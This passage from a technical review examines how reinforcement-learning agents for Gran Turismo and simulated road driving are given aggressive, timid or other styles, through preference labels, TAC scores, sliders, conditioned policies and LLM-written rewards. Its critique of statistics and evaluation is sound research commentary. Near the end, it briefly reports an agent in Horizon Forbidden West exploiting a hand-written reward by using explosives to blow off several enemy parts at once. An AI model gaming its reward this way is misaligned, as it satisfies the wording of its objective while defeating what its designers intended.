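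It would be better to let annotators answer with a tie or "I can't tell." The drone annotator could skip a pair and did so for 64 of 1,064. It would also be better to record who gave each answer, so that the program can fit a separate reward for an expert who consistently disagrees with the others.

Merk and colleagues deal with uncertainty in the fit itself. They train five reward networks and use the spread of their predictions:

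$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the networks' average return for a clip, $\sigma$ measures how much their predictions differ, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The more the networks differ, the closer the probability is to one half. The full method, which also encourages exploration and resets the worst network, reached an average score of 382 on the loops, compared with 239 for a standard preference method. Each average covers only three runs, which varied widely, and the labels came from the hand-made score, so they contained no human disagreement. Five networks trained on the same mixture of two people's labels could also make very similar predictions that reflect a compromise neither person wants.

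### One move in different situations

The same person may also judge the same move differently in different places. A dive down the inside can be bold in a slow, wide corner and reckless in a fast one. *DriveCritic* found a similar problem in a rule-based driving score that marked human drivers down for slow progress, even though many had good reasons to go slowly and going faster could be unsafe or discourteous. In the simulator study by Basu and colleagues, the gap between people's own driving style and the style they preferred changed significantly with the driving task (p = 0.010).

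A single overtaking weight rewards a gained metre equally in every corner. An engineer could let the weight depend on the place:

$$(w_o + u\,c)\,\phi_{\text{overtaking}}$$

where $c$ is 1 in fast corners and 0 elsewhere, and a negative $u$ makes the agent more careful in the fast ones. The formula is easy to add, but a label for a three-lap race covers every corner three times and doesn't identify the one that mattered. Fitting $u$ would be much easier with labels for short clips.

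### Shorter clips and fewer labels

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC needs whole races. They kept the experts' 118 labels but calculated returns from segments of 50 to 1,000 steps, cut from races of 2,040 to 12,407 steps. Segments of at least 500 steps gave TAC scores comparable to those of the full races, while shorter ones agreed less well. At GT Sophy's ten steps a second, 500 steps are 50 seconds. (At that rate, 2,040 steps would be less than three and a half minutes, too short for three laps of Sarthe, so either the shortest recording is incomplete or the step rate was different.)

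The experts watched whole races and only the calculation used segments, so the test doesn't establish that experts can judge 50-second clips as well as they judge races. If they could, watching one clip from each of the 79 races would take 66 minutes instead of about 18 hours. But an agent that hits five cars in 14 minutes would hit none in about three quarters of randomly chosen 50-second clips, and an expert might call those clips timid.

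The result may also follow largely from discounting. Muslimani and colleagues define TAC with discounted returns, and with their discount factor the first 500 steps carry 99.5% of the total weight, the first 100 carry 65% and the first 50 carry 41%. They don't specify where in each race the segments came from. If the segments started at the beginning and the calculation used this factor, 500 steps had to give nearly the same score as the whole race, whatever happened later. If the segments came from random places, the result would instead mean that an agent's style is fairly steady over a race. No single length suits every task either, since 1.25 seconds was enough for judging a drone's loops.

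Muslimani and colleagues also tested how many labels TAC needs. For several reward functions with random weights on overtaking and collisions, they calculated TAC on 30 random samples each of 25, 50, 75 and 100 labels. The average score hardly changed with sample size, and the standard error fell as the samples grew. They take this as evidence that TAC is robust with few labels. But without ties, random samples give the same score as the full set on average, however good or bad the labels are.

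Someone with only one small sample needs to know how much scores vary between samples. For a reward with a true TAC of 0.77, scores from 25 independent labels would have a standard deviation of about 0.13, and scores from 100 labels about 0.06. Twenty-five labels therefore can't reliably distinguish a TAC of 0.77 from one of 0.67, and labels derived from rankings are less informative than independent ones. The test also only scored ready-made rewards, so it doesn't show how many labels are enough to learn a style. Leaving out a few of the 21 groups of races at a time and refitting the weights would give a better idea, and would take very little computation because it doesn't require training an agent.

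## Checking a learned style against the intended one

A learned style needs three checks: whether the reward ranks drives as the labeller did, whether the trained agent behaves as expected, and whether people recognise the style. All three are needed because a reward can rank the labelled drives well and still train an agent that drives in the wrong style, and an agent can produce the expected measurements and still look wrong to anyone watching it. Muslimani and colleagues report results for the first two checks, but no blind human rating of their finished racing agents.

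### Agreement with the experts

TAC, which compares a reward's ranking of the labelled pairs with the labeller's, provides the first check. All six aggressive rewards fitted with Soft-TAC score 0.77, so if there are no ties, they agree with the experts on roughly 88 pairs in 100. (No whole number of agreements among 118 untied pairs gives a TAC of exactly 0.77, since 104 gives 0.76 and 105 gives 0.78. There may be a tie, or the team may have scored only some of the pairs.)

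This is good agreement, but it's hard to know how good without a comparison. Muslimani and colleagues describe no held-out labels, so the score probably comes from the same pairs that set the weights. With only two adjustable weights, that shouldn't inflate it much. They also give the default reward's TAC for Lunar Lander but not for Gran Turismo 7, although calculating it needs no training. This is a bigger gap, because if the default reward already agreed with the experts on 80 pairs in 100, learning the weights would have added little.

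### Timid rewards that contradict the timid labels

The timid rewards do far worse. All twelve have a negative TAC, so they contradict most of their own labels. Muslimani and colleagues list these scores in an appendix without discussing them. Yet the agents trained on the Soft-TAC versions drove cautiously, averaging one collision per three-lap race, compared with 4.4 for agents trained on the default reward.

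The timid labels are presumably the aggressive ones reversed. If so, a reward that scores -0.27 on the timid labels scores +0.27 on the aggressive ones, so it usually gives the rougher race the higher return. Reversing the sign of every weight in an aggressive reward would then give a timid TAC of 0.77, but it would also reverse the weight on progress, and the agent would earn reward by driving backwards.

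The limits on the fit probably explain the negative scores, although this is an inference. Timid drivers close fewer gaps, so fitting to the labels lowered the overtaking weight to zero, the lowest value allowed. At zero, the overtaking term could no longer distinguish the races, so the collision penalty alone had to outweigh all the fixed terms.

The scores themselves contain evidence that the fixed terms matter. With the overtaking weight at zero, the return of a race is

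$$G = F - w_c\,\Phi_c$$

where $F$ is the total of the fixed terms, $w_c$ the collision penalty and $\Phi_c$ the collision total. If $F$ were the same for every race, any positive penalty would produce the same ranking and the same TAC. Instead, TAC rises from -0.32 at a penalty of 0.82 to -0.24 at 4.87. Agreement improves as the fixed terms lose influence, so they seem to favour bolder driving. Progress is the obvious suspect. If the program discounts later rewards, the opening half-minute dominates the return, and a driver who charges into the pack gets further in that time.

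Suppose the bolder of two invented races has 500 from the fixed terms and a collision total of 20, while the calmer one has 450 and 5. At a penalty of 0.82, the returns are about 484 and 446, so the bolder race scores higher under the supposedly timid reward. The calmer race scores higher only if the penalty is above about 3.3.

Fixed terms can't be the whole explanation, because raising the penalty sixfold gained only about five pairs out of 118. Five of the six cross-entropy fits also stopped at a penalty of 0.82 or 0.83, far below the limit of 15, which suggests that some labels were lowering it. A timid label lowers the penalty only if the race the experts called more timid had the larger collision total. This could easily happen when other cars keep hitting a careful driver, since the feature doesn't distinguish who caused the contact.

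(A sign error in the table would also produce negative scores. But then the larger penalties learned with Soft-TAC would agree with the timid labels less well than the smaller ones, which would be odd for a loss designed to maximise agreement.)

The agents could still become timid because training uses the reward for each step, not the ranking of the 79 races. The timid Soft-TAC rewards penalize contact at least four times as heavily as the default does and give no reward for closing on a rival, so an agent that starts behind 19 cars has little reason to get among them. An engineer who rejected every reward with a negative TAC would have rejected these too. In Lunar Lander, by contrast, a hand-tuned reward had a TAC of 0.73, but the agents trained on it rarely landed on the pad. A low TAC is a good reason to look for a missing feature or a badly placed limit, but it doesn't predict how the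 agent will drive.

### What the behaviour counts measure

For the second check, Muslimani and colleagues use four measures of a race.

| Measure | What the program records | What it can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Contacts in which the car's velocity towards an opponent exceeds a threshold | A deliberate push and a late reaction |
| Departures from the track | Each time any of the four tyres leaves the track surface | Cutting a corner and losing control |
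| Overtaking attempts | Each time the car moves from behind an opponent to ahead of it, with the two within 40 metres of each other | A bold pass and an easy one |
| Final place | Position at the finish, from 0 for first to 19 for last | A cautious driver and a slow one |

"Overtaking attempts" is a confusing name, because the program records only moves that put the car ahead, at least for a moment. It does not count a dive down the inside that the rival blocks, although many people would call that the most aggressive move in the race. If two cars swap places five times, it counts several attempts.

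A clumsy driver could do well on these measures. The aggressive Soft-TAC agents averaged 24 collisions per race, compared with 9.3 for the default agents, but both groups made about four overtaking attempts and finished in about the same place. That is roughly six collisions per attempt for the aggressive agents and a little over two for the default agents. Muslimani and colleagues suggest that heavy contact can spin the car and running off the track slows it, which would cancel out the gains from driving assertively. Their explanation is plausible, but a driver who brakes too late would produce much the same figures.

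Simple clumsiness is less likely because the aggressive Soft-TAC rewards had a high overtaking weight and almost no collision penalty, which gave the agents a reason to force their way past other cars. Clumsiness is still possible, because an agent that is barely penalized for hitting other cars may never learn to judge its braking behind them.

Running the same agent alone on the track would help to distinguish aggression from clumsiness. A clumsy driver leaves the track even on an empty lap, while an aggressive one should do so mainly near rivals. Looking at the seconds before each collision would also help to show whether the agent was going for a gap or just running into the car in front.

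The ranked races could easily be used to test the measures themselves. A program could order the races in each group by collisions alone, then by departures from the track alone, and so on, and calculate how well each order matches the experts' ranking. If the order by collisions matched closely and the order by overtaking attempts hardly matched at all, that would be a good reason to trust the collision count more. Muslimani and colleagues don't report such a comparison, though they propose analysing agreement feature by feature in future work.

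The racing counts also lack a human reference, such as how many collisions a person would have if asked to race aggressively. *PersonaDrive* (Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues, 2026) collected a human reference for road driving by having 15 people drive each of its simulated routes three times, once conservatively, once neutrally and once aggressively. Their average speed rose from 9.8 miles an hour to 13.2 and then 17.5, so the aggressive drives were 79% faster than the conservative ones. The paper's driving agent, which looks up similar moments in these recordings to use as examples, drove only 19.8% faster when it switched from conservative to aggressive. The agent drove on different routes, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but its speed changed in the right direction, and only the human figures suggest that its aggressive style may be rather mild.

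Whether a learned style matches the intended one also depends on how the instructions define that style. For aggressive driving, Srewa and colleagues told people to tailgate, cut off merging vehicles and go as fast as possible without crashing. An agent that has 24 collisions in a race does not meet that definition.

### Choosing which agents to report

A training run produces many versions of an agent, so researchers must choose which one to test. Muslimani and colleagues saved the policy every five epochs, which gave about 440 candidates in a run of 2,200 epochs, and tried each on a small set of cars. For aggressive driving, they discarded the slowest quarter, judged by final place and best lap time, along with any candidate that made fewer than seven overtaking attempts. For timid driving, they kept the 15% with the fewest overtaking attempts. They then ran the remaining candidates in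 all 552 cars and reported the one that drove most aggressively or most timidly.

The reported figures come from that same final run. The appendix doesn't define "most aggressive", but the main text gives maximising collisions as an example criterion. If the team chose by collisions, that choice would partly explain a high collision count.

The team selected policies this way because Wurman and colleagues had found that policies saved at different points can drive noticeably differently even after training has converged. To keep the comparison fair, the team applied the same rule to every reward, including the default.

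This makes comparisons within a style much fairer, though it can still favour a reward whose candidates vary more. If the candidates from two rewards both average 10 collisions, but with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the roughest of 100 independent candidates would have about 12.5 collisions under the first reward and 17.5 under the second.

Comparisons between styles are more of a problem because the two styles had different selection rules, which may have had a large effect. The default reward had the same weights in both comparisons, but its agents averaged 9.3 collisions in the aggressive comparison and 4.4 in the timid one. That gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance if the runs were independent.

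The default reward's gap can serve as a rough estimate of how much selection contributes to the difference between aggressive and timid Soft-TAC agents.

| | Gap between aggressive and timid Soft-TAC agents | Same gap for the default reward | Default gap as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 23.05 | 4.88 | 21% |
| Departures from the track | 7.29 | 1.17 | 16% |
| Overtaking attempts | 2.73 | 1.30 | 48% |
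| Final place | 1.56 | 0.97 | 62% |

The shares are largest for overtaking attempts and final place, the measures listed as filters in the appendix. The shares are only rough, because the default gaps other than the one in collisions are within two standard errors of zero, and selection may affect learned rewards differently. But the large difference in collisions probably comes mostly from the rewards, while selection could explain much of the differences in overtaking and final place.

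The settings table lists nine seeds (repetitions of training from different random starts) for aggressive driving and six for timid. The team compared groups of agents with the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every agent in one group with every agent in the other and counts how often the first group's agent has the higher value. One of the aggressive comparisons has a count of 33 and a p-value of 0.02, which fits six agents against six, where the maximum is 36, but not nine against nine. Muslimani and colleagues don't specify whether the default agents in the two comparisons came from the same training runs. If they did, the selection of runs would explain the whole gap between the two sets of default agents.

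Each reported figure averages 552 races per agent, so luck has little effect on the final measurement. Selection must therefore mostly find policies that really do drive more roughly or more gently. A game studio that wants an aggressive opponent can reasonably use the roughest policy, but some of that policy's style then comes from the search among candidates rather than from the learned reward.

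The filter may have been less reliable. Every aggressive candidate that passed it made at least seven overtaking attempts on the small set of cars, but the reported agents averaged about four across all 552 cars. The filter for fast driving required lap times below 97.9% of the built-in driver's, but the reported cross-entropy agents averaged 99.6%. The small set may have contained unusually favourable cars, or some candidates may have passed by luck.

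Averaging several policies from the end of each run, as the team did for Lunar Lander, Hopper and Reacher, would avoid most of these problems. Reporting that average beside the selected agent's result would show how much of the style came from the search.

### Asking people who watch the agent

The third check needs human raters. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used them to test a system for road cars that learns a person's habits and also accepts instructions such as "I'm in a rush". Thirty people drove twenty scenarios in a simulator, and the system learned from 25 of the drivers. Ten evaluators then compared recordings of a driver with the system's imitation of that driver and rated the similarity from 1 to 10.

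The system's imitations of four drivers, two of whom it had not learned from, received average ratings between 7.8 and 8.7. An earlier method, which adjusts the balance between speed and comfort, received between 3.5 and 6.2. Wang and colleagues don't mention including imitations of the wrong driver, which would have shown how high a rating any competent drive gets.

They also had a program sort the imitations into clusters of similar drivers and count how often each one landed in the right cluster. Across the ten drivers with both results, the correlation between this score and the human ratings comes to 0.96. This is useful evidence that the automatic score measures something people can see, but there is no such evidence yet for the racing counts.

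Their separate test of aggressive, neutral and conservative driving is less convincing because the evaluators knew which style each clip was meant to show. Five evaluators scored each clip from 0 to 10 based on how well it followed the instruction, how efficient and smooth the driving was, and how safe it seemed. Averaged over the evaluators and four kinds of scenario, the system scored 8.3 for conservative driving, 8.5 for neutral and 8.3 for aggressive. SimLingo, the existing model the team built it on, scored 6.8, 7.1 and 6.9.

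The new system clearly did better, but SimLingo's scores of about 7 out of 10 for both conservative and aggressive driving are suspiciously high. In the team's driving tests, SimLingo drove almost the same way whatever the instruction, and its average speed rose only from 7.2 metres a second with conservative instructions to 7.7 with aggressive ones. The evaluators may have been rewarding competent driving, or seeing the style they had been told to expect.

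The individual scores also suggest that personal taste affected the ratings, though the averages show almost no sign of it. Two evaluators gave their highest scores to conservative driving, two to aggressive driving and one to neutral driving, each doing so in every scenario and for all three models.

### A blind test for the racing agents

For a better test, the team would set aside several whole groups of ranked races before fitting a reward and use them only to calculate TAC at the end.

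The agents would also race on a new track. Muslimani and colleagues did this for fast driving. They took the reward fitted to laps of Sarthe and used it to train agents on Autodrome Lago Maggiore, where the Soft-TAC agents were about half a second a lap faster than the default ones. They report no such test for aggressive or timid driving, where it would arguably be more informative. Sarthe has long straights where a car can use a rival's slipstream to pass, while Maggiore has complicated sequences of corners, so passing there probably depends more on braking and on who gives way.

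Raters who had not labelled the original races would watch clips in random order, without knowing which reward had trained the agent or which styles the team intended. They would first describe the driver in their own words, since asking about aggression suggests an answer. Then they would choose the more aggressive of two clips with the same car, opponents and starting position, or say they couldn't tell. They would also judge whether each contact looked deliberate, careless or the other driver's fault. Clips of skilled players asked to race aggressively, and of beginners trying to race cleanly, would show whether the raters can distinguish aggression from clumsiness.

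A test of thirty comparisons between aggressive and default agents, five for each of six trained pairs, would give a rough first answer. Someone guessing would pick the aggressive agent at least 21 times only about 2% of the time, while someone who can recognise it three times in four would reach 21 about 80% of the time. Both figures assume that the answers are independent, but answers about repeated clips of the same agent are not. With two 50-second clips per comparison, the test would take 50 minutes to watch.

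Raters would need more carefully chosen clips to judge timid agents. Timid agents finished close to last on average, so a random clip may show a car alone on the road, and raters could not tell from that whether its driver is timid or just slow. They would need to see moments when the agent had a safe chance to pass and, ideally, what a default agent did in the same situation.

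## Other ways to give a car a chosen style

An agent trained on a learned aggressive reward drives in only one style, with a fixed level of aggression. To make it slightly calmer, an engineer has to change the weights and retrain it, which takes days in Gran Turismo 7. Several other methods avoid the retraining, the labelling, or both. Some still learn from comparisons between drives, while others let the user request a style with a slider, a set of weights or a sentence.

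### A slider trained from a scoring rule

*STAGE* trains a car to imitate human drivers and gives the user a slider for aggressiveness, from -1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive). The training data came from people driving in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers told them to vary their style, so on similar straight roads they followed a slow car in some drives and passed it in others.

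Ordinary imitation works poorly on data like this, because the same situation leads to two different actions and a network trained to match both may produce an action in between. To prevent this, a second network takes each recorded situation and action and represents the driver's behaviour as a single number, the style value, and a set of other numbers for differences unrelated to aggressiveness. The driving network receives all these numbers along with its view of the road. When the car drives itself, the user supplies the style value and the program sets the other numbers to zero.

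A Bradley–Terry loss trains the style value to be higher for the more aggressive of two recorded actions. The labels for which action is more aggressive come from a scoring rule that gives more points for higher speed and throttle. If another vehicle is within 20 metres, the score also rises as the gap shrinks and as the car moves away from its lane line, which the researchers treat as a sign of overtaking.

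The rule labels pairs automatically, so the program can compare as many random pairs as needed. With a continuous value, a user who finds "moderate" too slow and "aggressive" too fast can choose something in between. The loss depends only on which action in a pair is more aggressive, so a developer could replace the rule with human labels without changing the rest of the system.

Until someone does that, the style value can capture subjective judgments of driving style only as well as the rule does. Suppose a van pulls up close beside a careful driver. The gap to the nearest vehicle shrinks, so the driver gets a higher aggressiveness score for something the van did. If the driver steers wide to give the van more room, the score rises further. A person watching would probably not rate the driver as more aggressive in either case.

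It is also unclear what the comparisons add. The rule already gives every action a number, and the driving network could take that number directly as input. *STAGE* does not test this simpler version.

In 20 random scenarios, the finished system safely completed 92.1% of the distance on average, compared with 78.6% for a similar system with three fixed styles. Results varied so much between scenarios that this gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error. Removing the numbers for other differences had a clearer effect, reducing completion to 62.1%.

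The researchers also measured how closely the car could follow the changing style of a human drive. The slider version did better than the three-style version, but the target values came from its own style network, which gave it an advantage. No passengers or other raters took part.

The researchers acknowledge that the same slider setting can also feel different in different places. One value might produce full acceleration from a standstill but a slow turn at a junction, so the user may have to keep adjusting it.

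### Fine-tuning on aggressive drives

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) starts from a network that has learned to drive from ordinary road recordings. It plans the next four seconds as a series of eight points. The network is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plan over ten steps, so each run can give a different plan. Most of its plans are unremarkable, like most of the driving it learned from. For example, it tends to plan to stay behind a cyclist, while an aggressive driver would move into the opposite lane and pass.

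The researchers' system, TrajHF, changes this with 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving. To find them, Li and colleagues used records of drivers taking over from the car. For each situation in the clips, the network generates eight plans, and the program scores each one by its distance from what the aggressive driver did:

$$R = -0.5\,d_{\text{avg}} - 0.5\,d_{\text{final}}$$

Here $d_{\text{avg}}$ is a penalty for the average difference in position and $d_{\text{final}}$ one for the difference at the end of the four seconds. The program then compares each plan with the other seven:

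$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If the eight rewards average -2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a plan with a reward of -1 gets $A = 2$. Training makes plans with a positive $A$ more likely and the others less likely. A second term in the loss keeps the network close to its original behaviour, so that it does not lose its ability to drive while training on a small dataset.

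In this method, people supply examples of the style, and the reward measures how closely the network copies them. The reward isn't learned from comparisons, despite the "human feedback" in the title. Distance is also an odd measure of style. Li and colleagues didn't want to evaluate aggressiveness by distance from the human drive, because that distance can reflect a plan being too fast, too slow or slightly to one side without showing whether it overtakes. The same objection applies to their reward.

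They did use comparisons for the evaluation. Five professional annotators looked at plans from two models for the same scene, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better fitted the aggressive style or called them equal. The annotators rated the fine-tuned network better than or equal to the original in 75% of cases. For a version fine-tuned by plain imitation of the same clips, the figure was 65%.

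Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because ties count in favour of both models. If the annotators had called every pair equal, both would have scored 100%. The 75% means the original network looked more aggressive in the remaining quarter of cases, and Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 75% were ties. They also picked the 199 test clips because the original network's style was clearly wrong there, so the improvement would probably be smaller on a random sample. The result still favours reinforcement learning over plain imitation, since both versions were tested on the same clips.

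Fine-tuning also narrowed the range of plans. On ordinary driving, the average plan's error against the human drive fell from 1.04 to 0.91, but the error of the best plan in each set rose from 0.37 to 0.58. The network has moved towards one style, so a passenger who wants a calmer ride needs a different network.

### Letting a passenger tune the planner

A passenger's choices can also set the car's controls without any reward learning in between. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, the car has a planner that repeatedly works out the cheapest path over a short distance ahead. The cost of each step is

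$$\ell = \Delta t\,\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{5} 10^{\theta_i}\,\phi_i\Big)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time the step takes. The five features $\phi_i$ are the squares of forward acceleration, braking, sideways acceleration, and forward and sideways jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). High weights make the car gentle and low weights make it quick.

Preferential Bayesian optimisation searches for the five settings $\theta_i$ that a passenger likes best. The program uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the passenger's satisfaction with every combination of settings and the uncertainty of each estimate. It chooses two combinations for which the better of the pair has the highest expected satisfaction. The passenger rides with both and picks one, and the program updates the model and chooses again.

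The passenger here compares the behaviour that each setting produces. The planner can use new weights immediately, whereas a racing agent would have to retrain before each question.

The researchers found that tuning more than three settings took too many rides to be practical. In one run, the standard method needed about 60 comparisons, or 120 laps of a 2.4-kilometre track. This added up to 288 kilometres of driving, some of it very uncomfortable.

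To shorten the search, the researchers gave the program a head start. They built a statistical model of human driving from laps by advanced drivers, whom they had asked to drive either comfortably or quickly. They then scored 3,125 settings by how well the resulting drives matched that model, and added the 243 pairs with the largest score differences to the program's data as artificial answers. The program treats these answers as less reliable than the passenger's, so the passenger can overrule them. With this head start, the first comparison already included a setting as good as the one the standard method took 60 comparisons to find. The advantage remained when averaged over five runs of each method.

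However, the passenger in these tests was another statistical model, built in the same way from a fifth driving style that the researchers had held back. A head start based on how people drive will help when the simulated passenger wants the car to drive like a person. Real passengers may want something else, like the students who preferred a more defensive style than their own. The car was also alone on the track, and none of its five features involves other vehicles, so this version can adjust how brisk or gentle a ride is but not when the car cuts in.

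### One policy for many settings

Sony's coachable agents, the work of Capobianco and colleagues, let the user change the style of a trained racing agent. The reward has a fixed part for the task and an adjustable part for the styles:

$$r(s,a;\theta) = r_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \sum_i \theta_i\, r_{\text{style }i}(s,a)$$

The designers write each style reward by hand, and the user chooses the weights $\theta_i$ after training.

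A universal value function approximator is a critic, a network that estimates future reward, that takes the reward weights $\theta$ as an extra input. Suppose that sliding through a corner earns 3 more for progress than taking it gently but causes 2 more units of tyre wear. Sliding then scores $3 - 2 = 1$ higher if the weight on saving tyres is 1, but 1 lower if the weight is 2. An ordinary critic learns only one of these results, while a critic that receives $\theta$ can learn both. The policy receives $\theta$ too. The program draws a new $\theta$ at random at the start of each practice episode and keeps it until the episode ends, so over many episodes the policy learns to drive for the whole range of weights.

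The weight can also be negative. With a weight of -1, the slide in the example is ahead by $3 + 2 = 5$, because the agent earns reward for wearing out its tyres. In Gran Turismo 7, a negative weight on saving tyres made the agent drift, deliberately sliding the car through corners.

The racing agent has five styles: overtaking, defending, saving tyres, saving fuel and aggressiveness. The first four have ordinary weights. For aggressiveness, the user sets two numbers that determine the size of a penalty zone around each opponent. The smaller the zone, the closer the agent can drive to other cars without a penalty. This definition is sensible, but the designers again chose it themselves, and it differs from the one behind the preference labels.

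The two main racing experiments tested tyres and fuel on Lago Maggiore. At the most careful settings, the car could go up to 60% longer before a pit stop but was 2 to 3 seconds slower per lap. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the race. In a hypothetical 30-lap race with 30-second pit stops, a set of tyres that lasts 10 laps requires two stops and a set that lasts 15 requires one. Saving tyres on every lap would reduce the total time only if it slowed the car by less than a second per lap, so the most careful setting would be a mistake. With an adjustable weight, a player can look for a better compromise without training a new agent.

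Learning a style also requires suitable training scenarios. To teach GT Sophy to manage its tyres, Sony had to extend the training scenarios to cover any pattern of wear that a race might produce, according to GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy Learns Tire Management and Fuel Consumption*.

Capobianco and colleagues ran more detailed tests in another game, Horizon Forbidden West, where the agent fights robotic animals and the styles are mostly preferences for particular weapons. When the user requested a different weapon mid-fight, the agent switched after an average of 3.5 steps, or 0.7 seconds. They don't report a similar test for racing, where a change from timid to aggressive might take longer to show because a rival has to be nearby.

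They also trained separate specialist agents for five of the fighting styles to see how much the flexibility hurts performance. For three styles, the specialists' win rate was 3 percentage points higher. For the other two, the flexible agent won far more often (99% against 71%, and 96% against 65%), though in one of those it followed the requested style less closely. Learning several styles at once may have helped the agent explore. These results are encouraging for racing, but the same comparison in racing would be better evidence.

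Hand-written style rewards can still go wrong. In one fighting style, the agent was rewarded for removing parts from its enemies, but the designers had not distinguished between detaching a part and destroying it. The agent learned to use explosives, which blew off several parts at once.

A conditioned agent could make preference data much more useful. If $\theta$ included the overtaking weight and collision penalty, one training run would cover many strengths of an aggressive style, and experts could watch several of them and choose. Preferential Bayesian optimisation would also become practical, since the agent could drive with each new setting without retraining.

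### The same idea on city streets

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a similar agent for simulated city traffic. The user sets weights for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. The reward for reaching the destination and avoiding collisions does not depend on these weights.

The critic differs slightly from Sony's. It gives a separate estimate for each objective, and these estimates are multiplied by the user's weights when the policy learns which action to take. An extra term in the loss penalises estimates whose balance doesn't match the weights. In training, the four weights always add up to 1, so raising the weight on speed lowers the weight on comfort or another style.

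The reward for aggressiveness is

$$r_{\text{agg}} = 0.1\,|a_{\text{long}}| + 0.1\,|a_{\text{lat}}| + 0.3\,|\omega| - 0.2\,|\Delta a_{\text{long}}|$$

where $a_{\text{long}}$ and $a_{\text{lat}}$ are the forward and sideways acceleration and $\omega$ is the rate at which the car turns. The last term discourages rapid switching between throttle and brake. Other road users do not appear in the formula. A car throwing itself around an empty roundabout earns a high score, while one that tailgates at a steady speed on a straight road earns nothing. "Sporty", a word the researchers also use, describes this style better.

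Surmann and colleagues tested the weights in 480 drives. Average acceleration and jerk both rose significantly with the weight on aggressiveness (p < 0.001), and jerk fell as the weight on comfort increased. At one junction, the car reached a sideways acceleration of 4.2 metres per second squared on the aggressive setting, compared with 0.9 on the comfortable one. The agent therefore responds to its settings, but the aggressive reward function rewards acceleration, so successful training should produce more of it. Nobody rode in the simulator or watched the drives to judge whether the car seemed aggressive.

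The agent also drove poorly. Averaged over all settings and seven routes, it completed 57% of the route and had a driving score of 42%, which combines completion with penalties for collisions and other infractions. It ignored traffic lights, which the study didn't cover. Some of what a passenger takes for style in such a car may be poor control.

### Describing the style in words

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues described the driving style they wanted in a sentence instead of setting weights. In their main experiment, they asked for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The system then ran four rounds of the same steps.

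1. A language model, GPT-4o, wrote ten reward functions as computer code, each a weighted sum of several features.
2. A filter kept the five that agreed best with the preferences collected so far, as measured by a version of TAC.
3. The system trained an agent on each of the five rewards.
4. GPT-4.1, a model that can process images as well as text, compared every pair of agents using race video and data from the game. A Bradley–Terry model turned its choices into a ranking.
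5. A person watched the top agent and wrote comments, which the language model used when it revised the reward for the next round.

After the last round, the researchers trained for longer with the winning reward and compared the result with GT Sophy. An agent counted as valid only if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
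|---|---|---|---|
| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better average finishing place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The human comments mattered, since a difference as large as 10 against 3 would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Generating more rewards per round may also have helped, but the differences of 10 against 8 and 3 against 1 are too small to be sure. One of the researchers wrote all the comments, and a player who knows nothing about reward functions might write less useful ones.

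The person wrote only a few comments, but the search took a lot of computation: four rounds of five agents, each trained for 300 epochs, or 6,000 epochs in total. A production version of GT Sophy takes about ten days to train for 1,500 epochs, so the search needs roughly 40 days on the same equipment, not counting the final training run. Training the agents in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Each new style needs another search, and the finished agent can't change its style while driving.

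Ma and colleagues checked the model's judgements against those of ten people who knew the game. The people, who judged the same pairs without knowing which agents they showed, agreed with each other 78.5% of the time, and the model agreed with them 74.1% of the time. That is remarkably close, but the model relied heavily on the game's data. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63.0%, while the people had only the video. A model like this could probably take over much of the labelling for a style that shows up in speed and position data. It would be less reliable for something like intimidation, which people might notice on screen but the data may not capture. (Both models are now well out of date, so current ones may do better.)

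The human figure is also useful as a measure of how far people agree about racing. The agents in these pairs were only partly trained and probably differed in basic competence as well as sportsmanship. If people disagree on a fifth of such pairs, they might disagree more often about two competent drivers who differ only in style.

The study also provides a rare test of whether TAC can predict which rewards will train better agents. TAC did clearly better than guessing only once it had about 100 of the 400 preferences available from the vision model. Each run of the main experiment collected ten preferences per round, so the filter probably contributed little.

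Most of the generated rewards used sensible features. All 200 had terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 59% rewarded clean overtaking. The researchers could make almost any of the rewards correlate nearly perfectly with the best one by adjusting only the weights. This suggests that the language model was better at choosing features than at weighting them. A combined method could use a language model to propose features from a description and then fit the weights to people's preference labels.

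This wouldn't always work. Ma and colleagues retrained an agent on a reward with adjusted weights. Although this reward was almost perfectly correlated with the reference reward, the agent finished in better places but had more collisions than expected from the reference reward.

The system also taught agents to race in reverse and to drift as much as possible. The researchers judged that one run was enough for each. Both behaviours are unusual but very easy to describe in words.

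### When comparisons are worth the trouble

| Method | What people supply | What the program learns | Can the style change while driving? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rewards in Gran Turismo 7 | Rankings of races, turned into 118 labels | Two reward weights, then a policy | No | Collisions, track departures, overtaking, finishing place |
| *STAGE* | Varied human drives and a scoring rule | A style value and a policy that imitates drivers | Yes, with a slider | Distance completed, match with its own style value |
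| TrajHF | Clips of aggressive human driving | A fine-tuned trajectory generator | No | Blind human comparisons, distance from human drives |
| Preferential Bayesian optimisation | Choices between pairs of drives | Five planner settings | Yes, by changing the planner's settings | Satisfaction of a simulated passenger |
| Coachable agents | Hand-written style rewards, then a setting | One policy for many settings | Yes | Tyre life, fuel range and lap time in racing |
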